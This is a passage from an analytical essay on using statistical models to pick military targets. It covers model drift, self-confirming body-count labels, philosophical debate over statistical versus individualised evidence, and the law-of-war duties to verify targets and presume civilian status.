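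Phone-based models lose accuracy even in less extreme conditions. Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024), in *Time Is (Not) Money*, trained a model to predict household wealth from phone records in Haiti, then applied it to the same 505 people about two years later. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth fell from 0.44 to 0.37. Some households had become richer or poorer relative to others, the pandemic had probably changed how people used their phones, and more conversations had moved to apps that left no call record. The researchers had started with 1,129 people matched to phone records. Most of the others had lost their lines by the end, and a lost line's number can be reassigned to a stranger.

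The Haitian model predicted wealth rather than membership of an armed group, and households had no reason to deceive it. Because fighters do have a reason, a model that tries to identify them may stay accurate for less than two years.

Some changes are easier to correct for than others. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of Polish intensive-care patients from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift from structural drift. In level drift, the overall risk changes but each factor keeps its relative weight, so adjusting the baseline is enough. In structural drift, the weights become wrong and developers have to refit the model. The Polish data showed mainly level drift. The model overpredicted deaths in the final years but still ranked patients well by risk. This suggests that adjusting an old model may sometimes be enough to keep it in service, but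 the result may not carry over to military targets, who may change their behavior to avoid detection, as patients do not.

Refitting a model cannot help if its inputs stay the same when the outcome changes. Researchers writing for the World Bank found this when they used housing, education and other slow-changing facts to predict poverty during economic shocks. Families became poorer while those facts stayed the same, and more sophisticated algorithms failed in similar ways. Similarly, a man who left an armed group last month may still have the same contacts, address and phone.

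Collecting more unlabelled records does not solve the problem either. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that when a population may have changed in any way, such data can reveal that the inputs look different but cannot restore a guarantee about errors in each category. Somebody has to establish the truth about cases from the new population to restore that guarantee. An armed force would therefore have to repeat its sample checks throughout the war and include people the system had not recommended.

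### When the dead count as confirmed members

If officers record everyone they kill as a member, the measured precision of recommendations that end in a strike is 100%, whatever the real figure is. In the first example above, with 27,000 members and 9,700 others on the list, strikes on a random 1,000 of those people would kill about 264 non-members, and officers would label all of them as members in the records used to train the next model.

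*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop, in which the data that developers use to train or test a model depend on decisions made from its earlier predictions. A related problem is well studied in medicine. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours do not get it, although they would have benefited most. They die sooner, as predicted, so the model appears to work well even though its use harmed them.

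In that example, the deaths actually happen. But a strike cannot turn a civilian into a fighter, so if a system wrongly identifies a civilian as a fighter, recording the person as one only makes the prediction look correct.

Evidence suggests that such records have been unreliable in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, part of a 2025 joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, quotes an intelligence source who accompanied Israeli forces: "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." It describes a battalion in Rafah that killed around 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, though an officer there testified that all but two had been unarmed. It also cites an earlier Haaretz investigation, which found that only 10 of 200 people the army had reported as dead terrorists could be verified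 as Hamas operatives.

The army's totals varied with how it counted. Its Southern Command, relying largely on officers' reports, estimated in late 2024 that about 17,000 militants had died. A military intelligence database that matched deaths to named individuals listed about 8,900 in May 2025, including 1,570 "probably dead". The lower figure is probably an undercount, because it leaves out fighters the army could not identify by name and people who fought without formally belonging to either group. The army did not dispute the investigation's findings at first, but three weeks later it called the figures incorrect without explaining why.

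+972 Magazine does not report that anyone used these body counts to train or test a targeting model. If an armed force did, its recommendations would look far better judged by the officers' reports than by the named database.

Even records kept honestly would have a gap, which Liu and colleagues call selective labels. A court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have returned for trial. Similarly, armed forces investigate the people they strike more often than those they decide not to strike. If a reviewer rejects a recommendation and nobody investigates the person further, the records will not show whether that person was a civilian or a fighter.

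## Whether a statistical link is evidence about one person

Suppose the analysts have every figure right, and 76% of the people with both link A and link B really are members of the armed group. Someone who calls the links "evidence against him" could still mean any of three things:

- The links make it more probable that he is a member. On these figures they do, raising the probability from 3% to 76%.
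- The links are evidence about him, and not only about the set of people who share them.
- The links are enough to justify attacking him.

The arithmetic shows only whether the probability rises. Since the 1970s, philosophers of law have argued about cases in which guilt is very probable but a guilty verdict still seems wrong. Many think these cases lack evidence about the individual, though they disagree about what counts as such evidence and whether courts should care about it.

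### Probable guilt without a verdict

L. Jonathan Cohen, a British philosopher, published one of the best-known hypothetical cases in 1977. The organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats but have sold only 499 tickets, and they sue one spectator for the price of admission. Civil courts normally ask only whether a claim is more likely true than false, and the chance that the spectator sneaked in is 50.1%. If that is enough, the organisers can win against all 1,000 people, including the 499 who paid.

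A higher percentage doesn't remove the discomfort. Charles Nesson, an American law professor, imagined 25 prisoners in a yard, 24 of whom attack and kill a guard while one, who can't be identified, takes no part. Any given prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, yet it seems wrong to convict him on that basis.

Another case, the blue bus, grew out of a real lawsuit that the philosopher Martin Smith recounts in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* In 1941 a bus in Massachusetts forced a driver into a parked car and did not stop. One company ran the only bus line on that street, so the bus was probably its, but the state's highest court ruled that favourable "mathematical chances" were not enough. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a version in which the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses in the area. A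 court would not normally hold the company liable on that figure alone, but it would accept an eyewitness who recognised the bus as the company's, even if such witnesses are right only 70% of the time. The risk of error is the same, so it cannot explain why courts treat the two kinds of evidence differently.

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) describes two men who hate a third, follow him on a hunting trip and independently fire shotguns at him. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five. A single pellet kills the victim. The probability that it came from Tice's gun is 0.95, the same number as the score of the man with the messaging group and the phone number, but Thomson expects her readers to be uneasy about convicting Tice of murder. Tice at least tried to kill someone, whereas the man with the score may have done nothing.

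### A causal connection

Analysts would have a different kind of evidence from the two links if they intercepted a message in which a known commander ordered the man, by name, to bring two rifles to a certain house that night.

Thomson suspects that people who ask for individualised evidence want evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute. Her main example is a taxi that causes an accident in a town where Red Cab runs six of every ten taxis. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way to him. If a party Red Cab gave its drivers that evening became a drunken brawl, the party would help explain the accident. Red Cab's 60% share of the taxis neither caused the accident nor resulted from it.

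The intercepted order meets this test, because the man's serving under the commander would explain why the commander sent it to him. Whether the links meet it depends on how they came about. If the messaging group exists to plan attacks, his being a fighter would explain why he is in it, but if the group is for residents of his street, his address would explain that instead. The phone number meets the test if a fighter gave it to him along with a job to do, but not if the phone company reissued it to him and he has no connection to the fighter.

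Thomson also shows that evidence can be individualised for one claim but not for a more specific one. The victim in her example saw a taxi coming at her, which is individualised evidence that a taxi caused the accident. She could not see its colour, so what she saw is not individualised evidence against Red Cab. Similarly, the group's member list is individualised evidence that the man's phone joined the group, but not that he fights.

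A defender of the model could reasonably reply that links A and B are facts about this man, whereas Red Cab's share of the town's taxis is not a fact about the taxi in the accident. If the links are ten times as common among members, membership probably causes some of them. Thomson's view is compatible with this argument. She describes a rejected job applicant who shows that an employer's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population. She counts these figures as individualised evidence, although they are statistical, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection. By the same reasoning, link A could be weak individualised evidence, and it would be weaker if there were many innocent reasons for joining such groups. This argument would be harder to make for a bare statistic about where he lives, such as that 60% of the men on his street are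 members.

Thomson thinks individualised evidence matters because a jury that convicts the right person without it has done so by luck. She does not claim that such evidence makes guilt more probable, and she accepts that eyewitnesses are often less reliable than good statistics. Suppose a man holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery, and a friend tells him to throw them away because "I know you are going to lose". The chance that he will lose is 95%, but the friend isn't entitled to say that he knows, and the man could complain even if he did lose. Thomson thinks such a speaker needs something that guarantees the claim, and the more the listener stands to lose from a mistake, the surer the speaker must be of having it. An officer who certifies a target because of a score of 0.95 is in much the same position as the friend.

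### Whether the evidence would have been different

Enoch and colleagues also begin with lotteries. Someone whose ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning does not know that it has lost until he hears the result. If he checks the winning numbers in a newspaper, he does know, even if a possible misprint leaves the same one-in-a-million chance that he won. They explain the difference by sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, but the odds would have been the same. Likewise, if another company's bus had caused the crash, the Blue Bus Company would still have owned 70% of the buses.

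The test for link A is whether the man would still be in the messaging group if he were not a fighter, and he would be if the group is for his street. For link B, the phone company would have reissued the number to him whatever he did for a living. But the commander would probably not have sent him an order if he were not a fighter.

That last answer depends on how the analysts know whom the commander was writing to. If they know only that the message went to the man's phone number, the commander may have been writing to the fighter who used the number before. The man would then have received the order whether or not he was a fighter, so the order would add nothing to link B.

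Smith thinks sensitivity is the wrong test of whether evidence can support a verdict. A court can properly rely on an unchallenged witness even if, unknown to anyone, her evidence isn't sensitive because she would have blamed the Blue Bus Company whatever she saw. He also imagines looters carrying 99 stolen televisions out of a shop while one customer carries out a television he has paid for. Police stop Joe with a television and know nothing else about him. If Joe stole it on impulse, the evidence against him is sensitive, because he would have left with nothing if he hadn't stolen it. Convicting him on the 99% figure would still be wrong.

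Smith's deeper complaint is that a court cannot apply the test. The evidence against Joe is sensitive if he is guilty and insensitive if he is innocent, so nobody can say which without first deciding whether he did it. Enoch and colleagues make a more limited claim: witnesses can be bad, but even good statistical evidence fails the test. (The legal scholar Michael Pardo has proposed a different test, called safety, which roughly requires that a belief could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend their account against it.)

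The circularity is less of a problem for an officer who can investigate, because she can find out what the messaging group is for without first deciding whether the man is a fighter. Knowing the group's purpose will help her considerably in judging whether he would be in it even if he were not a fighter.

### What would need explaining

Smith proposes that evidence should give "normic support" to a verdict. Evidence does this if, given that evidence, the conclusion would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. If an eyewitness says the bus was blue and it was not, her false report needs an explanation. She may have lied, or another company may have copied the logo. If 90% of the buses are blue and this one was not, there is nothing to explain, because it was one of the other 10%.

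A man with links A and B could be a civilian without anything unusual having happened, because fighters have neighbours and cousins, and phone companies routinely reissue numbers. But if a commander orders a man by name to bring rifles and he is not a fighter, something unusual must explain this, such as a forgery, a code or another man with the same name. The score of 0.95 has the same weakness as the links, because even if it is perfectly calibrated, five in every 100 people with that score are not members, and this man could be one of them without any special explanation.

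Smith applies his test to all the evidence together, so facts that would each fail alone may pass in combination. For example, the man's phone might have been close to three different ambushes shortly before each began, when he had no known reason to be in any of those places. If he were innocent, that pattern would need some explaining. Phone records can therefore support a conclusion about an individual.

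Base rates still matter if the analysts found him by searching everyone's records. If one innocent person in 50,000 would be near all three ambushes by chance, a search through the records of a million adults will turn up about 20 innocent people.

Smith treats normic support as only a minimum requirement. Evidence can provide it and still leave guilt fairly improbable, for instance when witnesses of a certain kind are often mistaken. He would therefore keep a probability threshold as well. He also concedes that he has not explained why the law should care about normic support, which leaves him open to the objection that accuracy is what matters.

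### The case for relying on statistics

Individualised evidence also rests on generalisations, as the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). Courts believe eyewitnesses because people who say they saw something usually did. Analysts would find the intercepted order incriminating because commanders rarely give orders to people outside their command.

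Thomson grants that this may be true of all evidence. She replies that people can use statistics to judge how confident to be that a causal connection exists, but they are still looking for the connection. That answers the charge that her distinction is muddled. But Schauer's argument does defeat a cruder objection to targeting software, that facts about other people can never be evidence about this man, because under that rule nobody could interpret the intercepted order either.

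DNA matches are a harder case for those who distrust statistics. Police sometimes run a sample from a crime scene through a database and match it to someone they had no other reason to suspect. Courts have convicted people on little more than such a match, although Smith notes that legal scholars dispute the practice. His standard would block these convictions, since an innocent person can match by chance. Enoch and colleagues think their account can allow them, because the suspect's DNA would probably not have been there if he had not committed the crime.

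The DNA cases show that courts will sometimes act on a number, but they give little support for relying on links A and B. A coincidental DNA match is usually very unlikely, while on the figures above 24% of the people with both links are not members. A DNA sample also came from someone who was at the scene, whereas neither link places the man at an attack.

The most troubling reply is that preferring individualised evidence can lead to deaths. Enoch and colleagues ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children to live under. One system convicts only on the philosophically better kind of evidence, while the other also uses statistics and convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, also finds that such philosophical reasons do not easily justify a rule against statistics.

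The same argument applies to war. Suppose 95% of a model's recommendations are correct but only 85% of informants' identifications are. In 1,000 attacks, forces that followed the model would kill 50 non-members, and forces that followed the informants would kill 150. A commander who chose the informants because their evidence was individualised would have a hard time justifying the extra 100 deaths. Refusing to attack on either basis could also lead to deaths, because the fighters may go on to kill people.

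This argument is strong if the figures are right and the commander has no other choice. The previous section gave reasons to doubt that an armed force at war can measure precision so well. Commanders can often also combine the two sources, or investigate further before deciding. The argument shows that individualised evidence should not outrank accuracy, but it does not justify skipping a check that would improve accuracy.

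### Which group to count him in

The 76% figure comes from grouping the man with everyone who has both links. He also belongs to many other groups, each with its own share of members, and the problem of choosing which group to use is known as the reference-class problem.

In the earlier example, 9,925 people had both links, and 7,500 of them (76%) were members. Those 9,925 might include 2,000 people who work regular night shifts, of whom only 400 are members. The man's probability of being a member would then be 20% if he works nights at a bakery and about 90% if he does not work nights. All three percentages are correct for some group he could belong to, but a system with no data on working hours can produce only the 76%.

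The usual advice is to choose the narrowest group for which there is good data, but a group narrowed far enough contains only one person and provides no statistics. Choosing a group freely is worse, because it is easy to construct a damning one. In *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions*, the philosopher Renée Jorgensen, then publishing as Bolinger (2019), gives the example of a group made up of 99 murderous assassins and "you". Ninety-nine per cent of its members are murderous, but that is no reason to suspect the reader of anything.

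Bolinger therefore asks for a reason to think that belonging to a group is connected with choosing to act in a certain way. For example, people may join because they already want to act that way, or the group may put pressure on its members. A violent gang or an armed group can meet this condition, but whether the man belongs to the armed group is in dispute. The analysts know that he belongs to a messaging group, and a messaging group for a street or a football club gives no such reason.

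A group statistic can also become useless once someone knows more. In another of Bolinger's examples, a fleet consists of nine safe minivans and a motorcycle. Knowing that 90% of the fleet is safe does not reassure someone who has been given the motorcycle. Similarly, an officer who has read the group's messages and found only football fixtures should stop using the figure for everyone who shares a messaging group with fighters.

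Enoch and colleagues set the reference-class problem aside, partly because it affects eyewitnesses too. A witness who is right 70% of the time in general may do much worse at night. That is a fair point about courts, but a trial lawyer can ask the witness about the light, whereas whoever chose the model's inputs has usually settled which facts count long before anyone reviews the case.

### How far the comparison with trials carries over to war

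A criminal court punishes people for what they have done, but the law of war allows soldiers to attack someone because he is an enemy fighter, even if he is asleep and has never fired a shot. Some objections to statistical verdicts are therefore weaker when applied to targeting. For example, Enoch and Spectre argue in *Statistical Resentment* that resenting someone is fully appropriate only if he did the wrong and one has adequate evidence that he did, but a soldier who shoots an enemy fighter need not blame him for anything.

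People also act on statistics in many settings without complaint. Enoch and colleagues acknowledge that doctors diagnose patients this way. But a doctor is trying to help the patient who bears the risk of a mistake, while an attack kills the person the commander may have misjudged.

In other respects war is more worrying than a trial. A defendant hears the evidence and can answer it, and an appeal court may later free him. Nobody will ask the man with the two links where he got his phone number, so he cannot explain it.

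Enoch and colleagues base their own objection to statistical verdicts on incentives. If nearly everyone at a stadium has sneaked in and courts convict on that basis, a spectator will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy one. Similarly, a young man in a war might gain no safety by refusing to fight if his brothers, street and old phone number already put him above the threshold. This affects his incentives only if he has some idea of what puts people on the list. Enoch and colleagues accept that their objection lapses where the incentives are absent or other considerations outweigh them.

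### What the man himself has done

On one influential view, the test should be moral liability rather than membership. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *The Morality and Law of Targeted Killing*, argues that killing a suspected terrorist can be justified if the suspect is morally liable to be killed, meaning that he has forfeited his right to life through his own responsibility for a wrongful threat to others, for example by planning or preparing an attack. Killing him must also be proportionate and the best way to avert the threat.

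McMahan argues that a soldier fighting an unjust war is liable to be killed even while he sleeps, because he has committed himself to killing when he wakes. A soldier who fights for a just cause by permissible means is not liable, although the law allows his enemies to shoot him. A model trained to predict the label "member" would therefore not capture this distinction, which McMahan considers decisive.

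Liability also depends on what a person has actually done, whatever the evidence suggests, so a civilian with a score of 0.99 is still not liable to be killed. McMahan thinks it can sometimes be right to kill a person who is not liable, but only to prevent much greater harm to other innocent people.

Past conduct matters to him mainly as evidence. He compares two mistaken killings. In one, the victim never had anything to do with terrorism. In the other, the victim had carried out attacks but had since given it up. Neither posed a threat, but McMahan thinks the former attacker suffers the lesser wrong, because his own actions made the mistake reasonable. A stranger who received a fighter's old phone number from the phone company is like the victim who was never involved. (The philosopher David Clark (2025), in *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, draws a finer distinction, between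 losing a right and losing what usually comes with it, such as standing to complain or claim compensation.)

In *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, Bolinger (2020) asks what evidence a person needs before using force in self-defence. In one of her cases, an extremely reliable source wrongly tells a dignitary that a man called Alishan is an assassin. When Alishan comes over to shake hands, the dignitary shoots him with a taser. She is blameless, since she had every reason to believe the source, but Bolinger holds that she has still wronged Alishan, because he did nothing to give her that belief and could not have avoided it.

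On her account, a mistake wrongs its victim unless he did something that people generally know to be a sign of aggression, such as aiming a weapon at someone. Avoiding that act must not normally be too great a burden for anyone. The defender must also have made a reasonable effort to get better evidence and have no evidence to the contrary.

Links A and B do badly by this standard. Leaving a family's messaging group could be a real sacrifice, and the man may have no idea who used his number before him. If the armed force keeps its criteria secret, nobody can know what to avoid. Publishing them would help fighters to hide, which is a serious practical objection to applying her account in war. She developed it for individuals who must decide within moments, and leaves its application to institutions for other work. But if someone being followed through a car park must try to get better evidence,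 an armed force with drones, analysts and several days seems to have at least as strong a duty to do so.

Statistical evidence also creates risks for people other than the suspect. Jorgensen, writing under her present name in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that this is why it seems weaker than testimony from an equally reliable witness. If a force treats link A as grounds for attack, everyone in a messaging group with a fighter is in more danger, so mistakes do more harm and the force needs stronger evidence. But a person's own voluntary behaviour can lower the standard. An advantage of her explanation is that it does not depend on statistics being a defective kind of evidence.

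### A lead and a ground for attack

The same links can justify opening an inquiry without justifying an attack, because the cost of being wrong is so different. Thomson distinguishes the loss from acting on a claim that turns out to be false from the loss from failing to act on one that is true. If M is the first and O the second, a standard result in decision theory is that acting has the lower expected loss when:

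probability > M / (M + O)

Suppose that overlooking a fighter is 49 times as bad as investigating a harmless man. Investigating is then worthwhile whenever the probability that the man is a fighter is above 2%. If killing a non-member is nine times as bad as leaving a member alone, an attack is justified only above 90%. The threshold of 0.90 in the fictional case amounts to that judgement if the scores are calibrated. At 76%, the man should be investigated but not attacked. Investigating him makes sense even if link B only repeats link A and the true figure is 24%.

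Thomson would not accept the formula as a complete test for an attack, because a 95% chance passes it even though Tice's 95 pellets do not show that he killed anyone. For her, the heavier the potential loss, the surer we must be that a real connection exists. Looking up when a phone number changed hands does not require that assurance, and most objections to statistical evidence have little force against using it to prompt such a check.

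Looking into the man's case can also show why he joined the group and how he got the number, which is the kind of evidence that Thomson, Enoch and colleagues, and Smith all want.

If the inquiry finds nothing, the links carry less weight than before. Suppose that a week of surveillance would reveal something incriminating about 60% of real members and nothing about anyone else. A week without results then multiplies the odds that the man is a member by 0.4, and the probability falls from 76% to about 55%. An officer who then goes back to the original score because nobody has proved the man innocent is ignoring the result of the search.

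## What the law requires the decision-maker to know

Before an officer approves an attack on the man with the messaging group and the phone number, the law of war requires her to have good reason to believe that she may lawfully attack him. No rule mentions scores, thresholds or links. The law is fairly clear that she must check, but much less clear about how sure she has to be.

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mainly covers wars between states. More than 170 states have joined it, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it.

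### Who is a lawful target

In a war between states, forces may attack members of the enemy's armed forces at any time, whatever their job, so an army cook is a lawful target even while asleep. The main exceptions are medical and religious personnel, prisoners, and people who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. People who are not members of the armed forces are civilians, and Article 51 of the Protocol protects them "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

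Additional Protocol II, which covers some civil wars, has the same rule about direct participation, but it does not define who belongs to an armed group. A guerrilla could therefore be regarded either as a civilian who loses his protection each time he fights and regains it when he goes home, or as a member of something like an army, whom the other side can attack even when he is at home.

The ICRC proposed an answer in its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009). The guidance binds nobody, but it is the usual starting point for argument. It treats an act as direct participation if the act meets three conditions:

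- **Harm:** the act is likely to damage a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
- **Direct causation:** the harm follows in a single causal step from the act, or from an operation of which the act is an integral part.
- **Connection to the war:** the purpose of the act is to support one side and hurt the other.

Driving ammunition to a firing position at the front is direct participation in the fighting, but driving it from a factory to a port is not. If someone's regular role in an armed group is to prepare, carry out or command acts of direct participation, he has what the ICRC calls a "continuous combat function". The other side may then attack him at any time until he gives up that role. Recruiters, fundraisers and propagandists remain civilians unless they also take a direct part in the fighting.

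Military lawyers have complained that this test is too narrow. Kenneth Watkin, a former Judge Advocate General of the Canadian Forces, argued in *Opportunity Lost* (2010) that it favours armed groups, because a state's army cook is a lawful target while an armed group's cook is not. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* is broader and treats people who are formally or functionally part of a hostile armed group as lawful targets.

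Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, thought the continuous combat function test was too broad. His 2010 report noted that the treaty removes a civilian's protection only "for such time" as he takes part in hostilities, whereas someone with a continuous combat function can be targeted at any time. He also warned that forces might kill people who had already left that role, a mistake that old phone records make more likely.

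The error rate of a list can depend on which legal test is used, even if the scores stay the same. In the earlier example, 9,925 people had both link A and link B, and 7,500 of them (76%) were members of the group. Suppose that 3,000 of those members only cook, recruit or collect money. Under the American approach, all 7,500 members are still lawful targets, but under the ICRC's test only 4,500 are, or 45% of the people with both links. An officer therefore needs to know which definition of "member" the analysts used when they labeled people.

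### Doubt, and the duty to check first

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, an attacker who is in doubt about whether someone is a civilian must treat him as one. Similarly, under Article 52, an attacker who is in doubt about whether the enemy is using a house, a school or another normally civilian building to support its military action must presume that it is not. The Article 52 presumption does not cover things that are not normally civilian, such as a trench.

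Article 57 also requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are lawful. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that a target is not a military one.

The officer must first make every feasible check, and the presumption of civilian status then applies to any doubt that remains. Suppose she could find out in ten minutes when the phone company reissued the fighter's number. If she attacks without asking, she has broken Article 57 even if the man turns out to be a fighter. If she asks, gets no answer and is still in real doubt, Article 50 requires her to treat him as a civilian, and the blank field in the file does not count against him.

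States outside the treaty must still follow customary law, the rules that form when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Distinction is one of these rules, and Wolf thinks the duty to verify targets is likely another, both in wars between states and in wars with armed groups.

The presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt is more contentious. Earlier versions of the *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any such presumption. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised the manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law was cautious about civil wars, stating that an attacker must assess whether there are enough indications to justify an attack and may not automatically attack anyone who looks dubious.

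Some states that joined the treaty also narrowed the presumption. When the United Kingdom ratified it in 1998, the government declared that Article 50 applies only to "substantial doubt" that remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available, and that the rule does not override the commander's duty to protect his own troops. The point about protecting troops makes most sense for a soldier facing someone who may be about to shoot him, and is harder to apply to a man at home whose file military staff have had for a week.

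### How certain the attacker must be

The usual legal standard is that of a reasonable commander. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. The judges held that forces must not attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that he is a combatant.

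Under this standard, a commander's belief must be sincere and reasonable, but it need not be correct. An attack that kills a civilian may still be lawful if the enemy planted convincing false evidence. A commander who believes a score of 0.95 because he has never asked how often such scores are wrong may be sincere but unreasonable.

Armed forces and courts have used several other phrases:

| Source | Standard |
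|---|---|
| American rules of engagement | "reasonable certainty" that the target is a lawful one |
| President Obama's 2013 guidance on strikes away from active battlefields | "near certainty" that the target is present and that no civilians will be hurt |
| Israel's Supreme Court, in its 2006 ruling on targeted killings | thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activities, with a heavy burden of proof on the army |
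| The ICRC's 2009 guidance | the certainty that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances |

The "near certainty" standard was a policy that American officials thought was stricter than the law required, so a later president could drop it without changing the law. The ICRC's wording has a different weakness, because if an attacker needs only as much certainty as the circumstances permit, the standard seems to fall wherever intelligence is poor. The presumption of civilian status guards against this only if the attacker acknowledges doubt.

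None of these standards specifies a percentage. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that the certainty required varies with the situation, including the value of the target and the harm a mistake may cause. A soldier who has two seconds to decide at a checkpoint can't be held to the same figure as a planner who has two weeks. The decision rule in the previous section expresses much the same idea mathematically, since its threshold rises with the harm a wrong attack would cause.

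A percentage also doesn't show how thoroughly anyone has investigated. Suppose one man has a 76% chance of being a fighter based on two unexamined links, and another has the same chance after two weeks of surveillance and interviews. Article 57 forbids an attack on the first man, whatever the threshold is, because nobody has yet made the obvious checks.

Stating the standard as a number still has some merit, because officers may disagree widely about what "reasonable certainty" means, and nobody can tell from the words alone whether a list that is 70% correct would satisfy it. Someone must set a threshold in the software in any case. Wolf asks what probability is enough to treat a person as a target but doesn't offer a figure.

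A sensible compromise is to use a probability threshold as a minimum requirement. A force could send a reviewer only those people who meet a tested threshold, and require further grounds before making any of them a target. Commanders could then measure mistakes without treating the measurement as an answer to the legal question.

### What behaviour can show

American officials faced a version of this problem before they had modern targeting software. In Pakistan and Yemen, the United States carried out "signature strikes", attacks on people whose names it often did not know but whose behaviour fitted a pattern that officials associated with militants. In *"One Hell of a Killing Machine"* (2013), the international law scholar Kevin Jon Heller examined whether each reported signature could justify an attack under the law of war.

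He found that some could. Planning attacks, transporting weapons for the enemy or handling explosives can make a person a lawful target, and an attacker can know this without knowing the person's name.

Other signatures could not justify an attack even if the observation was accurate. These included being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity and "consorting" with known militants. A man can do either without fighting for anyone, and an attacker who treats either as sufficient has in effect reversed the presumption of civilian status. Heller also rejected the signature of armed men travelling in trucks in territory held by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, where many other people carry guns.

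Another group depended on facts that the United States was unlikely to know before the strike. Armed men heading towards a battle may be joining it, but the attacker may not know which side they are on. A "facilitator" may deliver bombs or merely rent out rooms. Heller concluded that an attacker would need more evidence about what such people were doing.

All of this assumes that an armed conflict exists and that the strike is part of it. Outside armed conflict, human rights law applies, and Heller thought that most signatures acceptable in war would not satisfy its stricter limits on killing.

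Link A, the man's membership of a messaging group with known fighters, is close to "consorting", and by Heller's reasoning it cannot make him a target. Link B is an even weaker reason to target him, since using a phone number that once belonged to a fighter does not help anyone fight.

A supporter of statistical targeting can reply that Heller examined signatures one at a time, whereas a model combines them. In Wolf's example of ten weak signs, someone who shows just one is only slightly more likely than other people to be a target, but 90% of those who show all ten are targets. The law does not prohibit combining evidence, and an officer who sees a man buy chemicals, visit a bomb-maker and photograph a checkpoint would be foolish to consider each fact alone.

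But the conclusion the signs support matters as much as their combined strength. The chemicals, the visit and the photographs together suggest an attack in preparation. Ten signs that a man knows fighters may establish very firmly that he does, but still leave open whether he has a combat function.

### Where the duties apply in a software system

Wolf divides the use of a targeting system into three kinds of decision and argues that the duty to verify applies to them all.

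**Legal qualification** means deciding who may be attacked in principle. Commanders can do this for one individual or for everyone in an armed group. When American forces declare a group hostile, for example, soldiers may attack any member they have positively identified. Wolf sees few signs that states intend to give this decision to software. A mistake here would affect every later step, however accurate the model.

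**Classification** means deciding whether a particular person belongs to the category. It first requires choosing a method, such as human analysts or a model, and the features to look for. Wolf separates features that themselves make someone a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, from proxies, which only tend to accompany those features. Changing phones often is a proxy, and so is wearing a uniform, because soldiers are lawful targets as members of the enemy's forces, whatever they wear.

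Soldiers may lawfully rely on a uniform as a proxy for combatant status, so relying on proxies cannot be unlawful in itself. In a conventional war, uniforms are so reliable that the chance of error is almost negligible. Soldiers also wear them to show which side they are on, and civilians know not to. Link A lacks this advantage, because nobody joins a family's messaging group to show that he is a fighter.

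Proxies can also depend on where the training examples came from. Wolf imagines a model whose examples of fighters come mostly from one ethnic group and whose examples of civilians come from another. The model may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter. If the armed force then uses the model in a district where the civilians belong to the first group, the model will recommend too many of them as targets.

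**Identification or location** means finding the person whom the system has classified. The force might use facial recognition on camera footage or track a phone as a proxy for him. This stage needs its own error rate and checks.

Lawyers have usually discussed the duty to verify in terms of whether a target is military in nature. Wolf argues from the purpose of the rule that the duty should extend to identifying the target during the attack. He describes a commander who carefully establishes that a factory is a military target, then orders his pilots to bomb from so high that they cannot distinguish it from the civilian factories nearby. If the duty covered only the first step, the commander could lawfully undo that careful work through carelessness in the second. A summary from the Yugoslavia tribunal supports Wolf's argument, since it requires commanders to collect good intelligence and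 to use available technical means to identify targets properly.

The argument is convincing for identification, which happens shortly before an attack. It is harder to apply to an engineer who chose the features two years earlier, perhaps at a private company. Article 57 applies to those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and she has not planned a particular attack. The more natural reading is that the commander who adopts her system takes on the duty and must find out which features she chose and how well they work.

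States usually take "feasible" in the treaty to mean practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Wolf considers a check feasible when the civilian lives it would save outweigh its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staffing or fighters escaping.

He compares two systems for which a slower calculation would halve the share of wrong recommendations. In the first, 200 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, so the slower calculation would prevent 100 mistakes. In the second, 10 of every 1,000 are wrong, so it would prevent only five. The same delay might therefore be required for the first system but optional for the second.

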